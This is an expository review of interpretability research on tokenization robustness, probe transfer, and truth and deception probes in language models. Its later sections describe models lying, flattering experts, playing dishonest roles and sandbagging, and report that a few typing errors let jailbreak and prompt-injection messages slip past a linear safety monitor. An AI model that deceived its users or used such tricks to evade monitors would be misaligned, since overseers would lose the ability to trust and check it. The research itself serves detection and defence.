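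In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models handle non-standard tokenization surprisingly well in English. Over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance when text was split into tokens at random and 90.8% when each character was its own token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages and found much larger losses for the same Llama model, averaging 24% with random splits and 41% with single characters. Gemma-3-12B lost 10% and 21%. Most of the loss remained when the non-standard split had nearly the same number of tokens as the standard one, so longer input can't be the main cause.

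Changing how text is split into tokens can affect tasks about letters differently from tasks about meaning. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples and then a question split into tokens at random. Its accuracy fell by 11.5 points on questions about letters and word length, but by only 1 to 5 points on six tests of general knowledge and common sense. Splitting words into single letters can make some information about letters easier to use, but it doesn't help with every letter task. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, but lowered its score on CUTE, a broader test of spelling and letter manipulation, from 68.0% to 52.7%.

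*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) measures how far the hidden state at the end of a programming prompt moves when the same prompt is split into different tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, this distance shrank during training in most layers but never disappeared, and it grew in the last layer. The last two layers in the analysis differ only by a normalisation step that rescales the vector, so the growth may partly reflect a change of scale. The paper reports absolute distances, which are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the states of different prompts are.

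Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether hidden states can still be used to match a sentence with its translation when the text is tokenized differently. They took the final-layer state at the last token and looked for the sentence in the other language with the nearest state. Changing the tokenization made matching less accurate in all three models, and Thai was the most affected language. But the final layer is usually a poor place to look for meaning, so matching with middle-layer states may well have been more accurate.

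*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) suggests why models handle words split into single letters as well as they do. Their hidden states come to contain the token that would normally stand for the whole word. Blocking attention among a word's letters in the early layers made this recovery worse, which fits the earlier evidence that attention combines the pieces of a word in those layers. Recovery has limits, though. In *TokDrift*, hidden states for code remained dissimilar even in the middle layers after certain spacing changes, which altered the text as well as the tokens.

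### Using a probe on a different tokenization

None of these studies trained a probe on one tokenization and tested it on another. Liao and Shi trained new probes for the text with slashes, so their results show that rhyme became more readable, but not whether a probe trained on the original text would still work. The hidden states moved, which suggests that such a probe could fail.

Suppose a new cut moves a hidden state from h to h + x. A linear probe with weights w and threshold term b then gives

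w · (h + x) + b = (w · h + b) + w · x

Only the part of the movement x that lies along w affects the probe, so a large movement can do less damage than a small one. If w · x is the same for every text, a new threshold corrects for it, as in the earlier example of red and blue items. If w · x varies from text to text, it acts as noise that changing the threshold can't remove.

For example, a probe whose two classes are centred at +2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1, makes errors about 2% of the time. If tokenizing the text differently raises the standard deviation to 1.5 and shifts every reading by 1, the error rate rises to about 14%. Resetting the threshold corrects for the shift but not for the wider spread, so the error rate falls only to 9%.

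A semantic probe should carry over to a new tokenization best when it reads the last token of a word in the middle layers, where the model has already combined the word's tokens. It should do better in English than in languages such as Thai. A probe on the embedding layer reads each token before the model has combined it with the others. If "boat" becomes "bo" and "at", the last vector is the embedding of "at", which contains no information about boats. Probes for token identity or position should fail almost by definition, and a syllable probe that has learned to count tokens will count the new tokens.

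A probe trained on one model can't be applied directly to another model with a different tokenizer. Even if their hidden states have the same number of dimensions, separate training gives the models different coordinates, so the probe's weights would be meaningless in the second model.

Training on varied tokenizations may help, although the evidence so far concerns models rather than probes. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on letter questions with random tokenizations, and its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions. The same model trained only on standard tokenizations lost 29.8% of its accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with Qwen3-8B and 1,116 English science questions. Fine-tuning on up to 30 versions of each question raised accuracy on both standard and random tokenizations, but the relative loss from random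 tokenization barely changed, going from 8.5% to 8.6%. A developer could similarly train a probe on hidden states from several tokenizations of each text, which would penalise directions that depend on the tokenization.

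## Why does training make some properties more abstract than others?

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a task that doesn't distinguish between meaning, sound and spelling. The best available explanation for why models treat these properties differently combines a mathematical theory of how abstraction develops during training with evidence that models tend to represent frequent facts more linearly than rare ones. Researchers didn't develop either one to explain rhyme or letters, so applying them to all four kinds of property takes some inference.

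### Signal and noise

The abstraction score α falls when the way a model encodes a property depends on the context. Yang and colleagues use "signal" for the part of a representation that depends on the property alone, and "noise" for the part that depends on its combination with the context. This noise isn't random. It is the interaction part from the earlier example of red and blue shapes. If ν is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the signal, the earlier formula becomes

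α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

The training data have signal and noise too. Let νx be the ratio of noise to signal in the inputs and νy the ratio in the targets, the outputs the network must learn to produce. If the targets label shape and colour separately, νy = 0. If the network must also classify items by whether they are "a red square or a blue circle", the targets contain noise, because the correct answer for a square is yes if it is red and no if it is blue.

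For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues solved the whole course of training exactly. They assumed that the output layer is always at its best setting for the current hidden layer. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

Suppose νx = 0.5, so the raw inputs have a score of 1/3. If νy is also 0.5, the square root is 0.5 and α = 1/3, so the network is no more abstract than its inputs. If either the inputs or the targets are noiseless (νx = 0 or νy = 0), α = 1, however noisy the other is.

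The square root comes from the speed of learning. Late in training, the squared length of each part grows as the square root of the product of its strength in the inputs, its strength in the targets, and time. Dividing the squared length of the noise part by that of the signal part cancels time and leaves √(νx·νy).

Early in training, growth is exponential instead, and the part with the larger product of input and target strength grows faster. If that part is the signal, α rises above its final value and then declines as the noise catches up. Smaller initial weights keep the signal ahead for longer, so α gets closer to 1 and stays there longer. In theory, then, a property could become less abstract with more training.

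### Depth and nonlinearity

In a linear network with L hidden layers, the noise ratio in the last of them ends at

ν = νx^(1/(L+1)) · νy^(L/(L+1))

so the inputs matter less as the network gets deeper. With νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.1, α is 0.63 for one hidden layer and 0.79 for nine, and it can't exceed the targets' own score of 0.82. Depth helps only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs.

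In the theory, α also moves steadily in one direction from the first layer to the last, but language models don't seem to behave this way. In *TokDrift* and in Acevedo and colleagues' experiments, the hidden states of texts with the same meaning were most similar in the middle layers and less similar at the end. Those studies didn't measure α, but a steady progression can't produce a peak in the middle.

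Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, applying either of two common types of nonlinear function to a layer's values can reduce abstraction, measured by α, but never increase it. The choice of function also affects what the network learns. A network with an S-shaped function behaves much like a linear one, but with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. With ReLU, noiseless targets guarantee α = 1 only if the signal in the inputs is at least as strong as the noise. They conjecture that this is why ReLU-like functions suit next-token prediction, where nobody can design clean targets.

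### Tests on trained models

Small image networks trained on red and blue cubes and spheres matched several predictions. Smaller initial weights led to a higher peak in α, and deeper networks ended with higher scores.

For larger models, Yang and colleagues mainly tested the claim about nonlinear functions. They removed the nonlinearity from one feed-forward block at a time in DINOv3, an image model, and compared the block's output with and without it. The score for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer. In the unmodified model, the score also rose with depth, as the theory predicts.

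Researchers tested 18 pairs of languages in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google language model, using 80 word pairs for each, such as "man" and "hombre". They subtracted one vector in each word pair from the other and averaged the cosines between these differences. Removing the nonlinearity from the last block raised the average cosine for all 18 language pairs, from a mean of 0.207 to 0.242. They also trained linear probes on 40 of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart and tested them on the other 40. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and only French–Spanish got worse.

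The gain is consistent but averages less than one word per language pair, out of the 80 words in each test. The property tested is a word's language, and the context is its meaning, so the experiment doesn't show whether meaning is more abstract than form. It also doesn't test the end-of-training law, which would require knowing νx and νy for a language model.

### Facts that appear together often

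Evidence on frequency comes from facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests whether one linear map can take a model from its hidden state for any musician to its prediction of the instrument that musician plays.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" calculated a linear map for each relation from how small changes in the hidden state affect the model's output, using eight examples per relation. For almost half of 47 relations in GPT-J, the map gave the model's own answer more than 60% of the time. For company CEOs, no linear method did so more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies in the dataset.

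In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared these maps with how often the two terms of each fact, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", occur together in the training data. They scored each map by using it to edit the hidden state at one subject and checking whether the model then gave another subject's answer. Across 24 factual relations, this causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the object.

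The average causality score exceeded 0.9 once terms had occurred together more than about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held at every stage of training tested, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than how long the model has trained. A model can also know rare facts without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score was 0.44, and the terms had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

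A more recent paper, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link with co-occurrence in OLMo-3-7B. The correlation was 0.46, below the 0.57 for the frequency of the object alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the paper used rank correlations and scored each map by its agreement with the model's answers.

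They found that what a name evokes by itself better predicts how well a relation's linear map works. They built a general map for each type of subject from prompts such as "Spain is known for", using no information about any particular relation. Relations whose answers ranked higher on this map tended to have linear maps that worked better, with a correlation of 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. This may be partly a frequency effect after all, since a name presumably evokes the things that often appear with it.

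All three studies test whether one map works for many subjects, not whether it works across many wordings, so they measure something related to abstraction rather than α itself. They also score only the first token of an answer. In OLMo-3-7B, the answer to where someone studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so first-token scoring makes a linear map look better than it is.

### Learning what helps prediction

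Frequency probably matters because a model learns whatever improves its predictions often enough. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), training brings the vectors of two contexts closer when similar sets of words can follow them. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models learn a concept faster when it contributes more to the overall pattern of which words follow which contexts.

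How consistently a property affects nearby words also matters. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes an idealised language in which each attribute of a word, such as being royal or female, affects which words appear near it independently of the other attributes. Linear analogies then hold exactly, which corresponds to zero interaction in Yang and colleagues' terms. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), such structure survived large changes to the co-occurrence counts because many words jointly support it. Learning a concept that many words express may therefore not depend on any one of them being frequent.

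The clearest experiment on prediction concerns truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both true or both false. Recognising that the first is false helps the model predict the second, because it should then expect a random answer instead of the right one. If a share ρ of the pairs is true, the most this can save per prediction is

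H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. At 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and a linear direction for truth appeared only after about 7,500. The direction took longer to appear when false pairs were rarer, and never appeared when there were none. This is good evidence that usefulness for prediction can create a linear representation. It doesn't show that the representation is abstract across topics, because each of the models trained on natural-language facts learned only one relation.

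Letters provide a second test. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* trained a small GPT-style model on text whose words were cut into pieces of up to three letters, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". It then used a non-linear probe to detect which letters each piece contains. The probe's accuracy was 50.1% for pieces that begin a word, which is chance level, and 80.3% for later pieces. English spelling restricts which letters can follow "ent", so information about letters helps the model predict the next piece within a word. It helps much less with predicting the start of a new word.

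When whole words were tokens, the probe reached 61.2%. Replacing each word with its own random string, used every time that word appeared, reduced this to 50%. The replacement keeps the text's grammar and meaning but breaks their links with spelling, such as the "-ly" in many adverbs. That model therefore seems to have learned about letters as a by-product of learning grammar and meaning.

### From facts to meaning, sound and letters

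Applying this to the four kinds of property is inference. Meaning affects the next token in nearly every text. Sound matters in only a few cases, such as verse, puns and the choice between "a" and "an". The position of a letter within a word matters even less often, mostly in acronyms, word games and discussions of spelling. This suggests that models encode meaning most consistently and learn separate, partial representations of sound and letters for the few tasks that need them.

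Several results fit this explanation. The direction for "a" and "an" works for invented tokens but has little effect on questions about sound. A token's first letter, which also matters for alphabetical order and initials, is much easier to decode linearly than its later letters. Word length, which rarely affects the next token, becomes clearly decodable only when the prompt requires it.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Token identity is useful everywhere, yet the probes that read it at most positions fail at the ends of words. Grammatical class matters in nearly every sentence, but in Pythia-1.4B the noun-to-verb shifts of different words had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Signal and noise explain the grammatical class result better, since what follows "book" as a verb has little to do with what follows "walk" as a verb. To become abstract, a property needs to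 be useful often and have similar effects in different contexts.

The theory is a poor fit for the cases that matter most here. It assumes that a property makes an equally large difference in both contexts, but rhyme matters in a poem and hardly at all in a contract. It also makes the wrong prediction for raw tokens in two languages. English and French words for vehicles mostly have different tokens and different likely successors, so νx and νy would both be close to 1 and α close to 0. Yet Gemma-27B can use the same query for "is a fruit" in English and Thai. Real models must find common structure that the simple network cannot build, perhaps by first learning that words in different languages play similar roles in their sentences.

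Nobody seems to have measured the abstraction score for all four kinds of property in one model. OLMo would be a good choice because its training text is public, so researchers could estimate how often each property helps predict the next token and compare that with the property's abstraction score. They could then train small models on text with different amounts of verse to see whether more verse makes the representation of rhyme more abstract.

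## Do probes for truth and deception carry over to new material?

Truth and deception depend on meaning, so one might expect models to represent them more abstractly than rhyme or spelling. Lie detectors rely on abstract representations because nobody can collect examples of every lie a model might tell.

Most studies score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lie or false statement above a randomly chosen honest or true one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the two in the wrong order. AUROC does not depend on the threshold used to separate the two classes, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors if new material shifts all its outputs.

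### Truth directions and the word "not"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and read the hidden state at the full stop. Their patching experiments had shown that the states near it influence whether the model labels the statement true. Their simplest probe is the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish word translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

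These directions also affect the models' answers. Adding a direction learned from statements about cities to Llama-2-13B's states for false translations moved its response 85% of the way towards its usual response to true ones. A logistic regression probe trained on the same statements classified about as accurately, but adding its direction moved the response only 33% of the way. As with "cat" and "happy" earlier, a direction that reads a property accurately can still be poor for steering the model.

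The probes weren't just detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones on some data where truth and probability conflict.

Probes carried over less well to negated statements. In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for the same statements with "not". The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned only after that. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents two features, truth (T) and something like a close association between words (P), as between "Beijing" and "China". P correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood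 in negated ones, so the truth direction is T + P for plain statements and T − P for negated ones. P is the interaction part that lowers the abstraction score. The change across layers makes sense if P starts out much longer than T and ends up much shorter. Training on both kinds of statement cancels P, because the average of T + P and T − P is T.

According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler showed in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes general truth with a part that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements separates the two. A probe can therefore fail on negated statements even if the model has a general representation of truth.

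### Seven tasks in three small models

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) are much less optimistic about transfer in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each answer to predict whether it was correct. The probes transferred among general-knowledge datasets but performed much worse across most other combinations of tasks.

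Probes trained on six tasks also did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Neither a weighted combination of the six separate probes nor a more complex network closed the gap. The experimenters then tried to set thresholds that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The most cautious method met this limit but accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% for an ordinary probe.

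Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in Qwen's hidden state, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of these numbers. They conclude that models have several irreconcilable "geometries of truth".

The transfer results support this better than the geometry does. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate substantial overlap. When several numbers carry nearly the same information, it is somewhat arbitrary which of them a sparse probe uses, so two probes for the same property can use different numbers.

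The labels also record whether the model answered correctly, which is different from whether a statement is true. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake may have no internal sign of it. A probe can then learn only which questions are hard, and hard arithmetic has little in common with hard biology. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found some support for this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where true and false were less clearly separated on questions that the model reliably got wrong. Azizian and colleagues' results count against using probes to flag wrong answers across tasks, but they are weaker evidence about how models represent truth.

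### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each of five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional (such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others.

They also tested two unusual kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. Then they asked again, adding an invented expert's biography and opinion, and collected the cases where the model dropped its original answer to agree with the expert. For expectation-inverted lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

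Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these lies. A probe trained on inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

The ordinary probes may detect both whether a statement is true and whether the model is doing what the user expects. The two signals would roughly cancel when the expectation is inverted, which would explain the score of 0.55 on inverted lies. A probe that detected only truth would score near 0, because the lies in this dataset are true, and one that detected only expected behavior would score near 1. Honest statements in ordinary training data are both true and expected, so the data can't separate the two.

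### What poor transfer can and can't show

A general truth direction can exist even if probes transfer badly. Suppose true and false statements differ by g + a in one domain and by g + b in another, where g is a shared truth direction, a and b are specific to their domains, and all three are at right angles to each other. Let g have length 1 and a and b length 3, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 in every direction. A difference-of-means probe from the first domain is almost perfect there but has an AUROC of 0.81 in the second, and the cosine between the two domains' probes is 0.1. A probe along g would have an AUROC of 0.998 in both domains.

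Training on both domains makes g easier to find, and this is how Ying and colleagues interpret their joint probe. But a joint probe's success doesn't prove that g exists, because even if g were zero, a probe along a + b would work almost perfectly in both domains by combining two unrelated cues.

The joint probe must rely on more than truth, because lies are true in the inverted dataset and false in the ordinary ones. No weighted sum of a truth feature and a context feature can handle this reversal, just as none could fit both versions of the question about vowel sounds. The probe must also use something besides these two, perhaps a feature for violating the user's expectations or a cue specific to the inverted dataset.

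A stricter test is to leave one kind of lie out of training and then see whether the probe detects it. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed a test of this type that used correct answers rather than lies. But Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets did transfer to new tasks.

Ying and colleagues also report that a modified cosine predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

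(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states barely vary. It shows that a low ordinary cosine can hide real agreement between probes. But the formula is also exactly the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and is nearly always right, any probe that agrees with it must be accurate too. The result is a useful diagnostic, but it doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't.

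Ying and colleagues found stronger evidence that general and domain-specific directions coexist. They trained a joint probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first five directions all worked across domains. After they removed the shared directions, new probes still worked well in one domain but were near chance in the others.

The general direction may have little influence on what the model says. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along most domain-specific directions made right answers to factual questions slightly more probable relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them slightly less probable. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

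### Probes that rank lies backwards

A probe's training labels alone can produce a score far below 0.5, even though such a score can look like evidence that the model is hiding the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earned rewards for reporting the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, and it learned to lie to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained to read the bit from conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

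In conversations with allies, the bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could learn either one. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the bit was still linearly decodable when the model lied about it.

The prompt states the bit, so this second probe might only be detecting a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a probe on a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. However, this model lied less reliably. The remedy also requires labelled examples of lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

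Yang, Chan and colleagues traced a similar reversal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the early layers, the direction from false to true is nearly the same whether the prompt asks for honesty or for lies. The two directions begin to separate around layer 9 and become almost opposite in later layers, so the abstraction score α falls from about 1 to nearly −1. The same happens when the model has to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, or to judge left and right from another person's viewpoint. Patching a few attention heads changed both the model's answers and the angle between the directions. This suggests that the changes in answers and angle have a common cause, but not that the rotation itself produces the lie.

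Adding context to a statement can also change its truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared the directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle layers.

These studies suggest that probes read truth best from the middle layers. In Jayabahu's game too, the probes trained only on allies worked at earlier layers and failed at later ones. But choosing the right layer is not enough, since Ying and colleagues read Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 and their probes still missed sycophantic and inverted lies.

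### Base and chat models

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with a general probe. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the directions for factual truth and sycophantic lies moved apart only when they used stronger regularisation, which limits the size of a probe's weights.

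Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether bringing the directions closer together reduces sycophancy. A score of 0.74 is too low for a dependable detector, so post-training can't be the only reason for the poor transfer.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared how six base models and their post-trained versions handle the truth of plain and negated statements. Probes decoded truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave poor answers about negated statements. Post-training corrected these answers, so it improved the use of information that the base models already had.

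These findings are compatible because Laubrock's probes show that truth is decodable before and after post-training, while Ying and colleagues used transfer scores to test whether different kinds of truth share a direction.

### Choosing which components to read

If a probe has learned the wrong cues, restricting its input may improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and on two datasets about insider trading.

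They first found the 100 principal components along which the hidden states for the role-playing data vary most. They then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on the target dataset, and ended up with 8 to 15 components on average. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. The table gives AUROCs for the two targets where the original probe did worst.

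| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe restricted to the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily transferred about as poorly as the original. This suggests that the original relies heavily on cues specific to role-playing, although the hidden states also contain information about deception that transfers.

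The third row is an upper bound because the search used labels from the target data. In a more realistic method, a language model reads the role-playing examples at each component's two extremes, describes the component, and judges how well it would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training set, and they didn't check whether the selected components affect the model's behaviour.

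Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, propose that probes read a block's centroid instead of its output. The centroid is a vector that describes how the output would respond to small changes in the input, computed by summing the rows of the matrix of these responses. The aim is to ignore information that is in the hidden state but doesn't affect what the block computes.

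Walker and colleagues trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish likely from unlikely text and tested them on Marks and Tegmark's statements. Probes that used centroids as input transferred better than probes that used activations. Since the training labels were about likelihood, it isn't clear that these probes detect truth. The experiment also didn't include lies.

### Is the concept missing, or did the probe miss it?

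Paraphrases give the clearest evidence that probes depend on wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines five kinds of model after fine-tuning on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" learned from a set of questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing individual words was enough to cause the drop. Because the dishonesty came from this fine-tuning, the result may not apply to models that lie for other reasons.

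Good transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about geography, and it perfectly detected lies about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, and Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template rather than deception.

When a probe fails on simple factual statements, it seems more likely that the probe has missed a concept the model represents fairly abstractly. Probes transfer from numbers to Spanish words and among five kinds of truth, and adding negated statements to the probes' training data fixes much of their failure on "not". This also fits Ravfogel and colleagues' account, in which truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the model's training text.

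The case for one abstract concept of lying is much weaker. To lie on purpose, a model has to represent the truth and say something else, but it needn't use the same signal for every kind of lie. Flattering an expert, playing a dishonest character and hiding a trade might each combine truth with different information about the user and the task. The joint probe could have succeeded by detecting either a general signal for lying or a collection of specific ones. Until a probe detects new kinds of lie in new formats, developers should assume that it covers only the kinds it was trained on.

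## Do monitors respond to content or to wording?

A monitor for harmful requests has to work on whatever people type, including messages full of typos. A few typos rarely change what someone is requesting, so if they make a probe less accurate, the probe must be responding partly to wording.

### How far a typing error reaches

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, measured how typing errors change hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the affected token, the errors rotated the hidden state vector by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, but hardly changed its length. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

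The error replaces one token with another, so the two hidden states at that position start from different embeddings, which helps explain the large rotation. The error can affect later tokens only through attention. In Llama, a typing error ten tokens before the end of a prompt turned the final-layer state at the last token by less than 5 degrees, but one kind of change immediately before that token turned it by 26 degrees. For comparison, the final-layer states at the end of two different prompts are about 35 degrees apart.

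David and colleagues measured this rotation only for errors that left the word's token count unchanged. Many real errors split a word into more tokens, and their effect may be larger or last longer. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b often fails to recover a word that a typo has split.

The models themselves usually interpreted a prompt the same way with or without errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared 594 pairs of responses, each pair generated from the same prompt with and without errors. It judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs, but that the two responses were equivalent in only 76.6%.

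### Why one measure barely moves and another drops

To test how this affects a monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 168,440 harmless and malicious messages from 29 public datasets. The malicious ones include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in material the model is processing for someone else, such as an email. The probe read Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer activations at only the last token of the user's message. The researchers then added about three small typing errors to each message, mostly near the end.

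| Measure | Clean text | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |

The AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but a developer can tolerate only false-alarm rates up to about 1%. If detection fell by 12 percentage points at every false-alarm rate up to 2% and stayed the same above that, the AUROC would fall by only 0.12 × 0.02, or 0.0024.

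The errors also affect messages unevenly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median malicious message kept its score, but the worst-affected 5% lost 0.49 or more. The few harmless messages with unusually high scores determine the threshold at 1% false alarms. A malicious message that loses this much can fall below that threshold but still score above nearly all the other harmless messages, so the AUROC hardly changes.

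The two measures differ much less when we compare error rates, because a small drop in a score close to 1 can be a large relative increase in errors. The share of pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order nearly quadrupled, from 0.20% to 0.75%. The share of malicious messages it misses at a 1% false alarm rate rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%.

A new threshold can't recover the lost detections, because the 85.4% was already calculated with a threshold chosen on the altered text, so that 1% of harmless messages with errors score above it. The errors therefore make the two classes' scores overlap more.

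### Reading more than one token

A small neural network that read the same position lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the linear probe, so a more flexible classifier doesn't help. Reading more positions reduces the loss. The table shows the change in detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, in percentage points, for errors near the end and for a stress test with errors in about half of all words.

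| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, equal weights | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, learned attention weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, highest scores only | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A few damaged tokens make little difference to an average over the whole message. When half the words contain errors, an equally weighted average includes all the damage, while the last two designs can give more weight to the tokens that are still informative. The last-token probe's performance drops less in the stress test than in the first test, presumably because fewer of the errors are right next to the position it reads.

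A developer who wants to keep a single-position probe can train it on text with typing errors. This reduced the loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points and did not make the probe worse on clean text. Some loss remained even though the training text contained most of the same kinds of errors.

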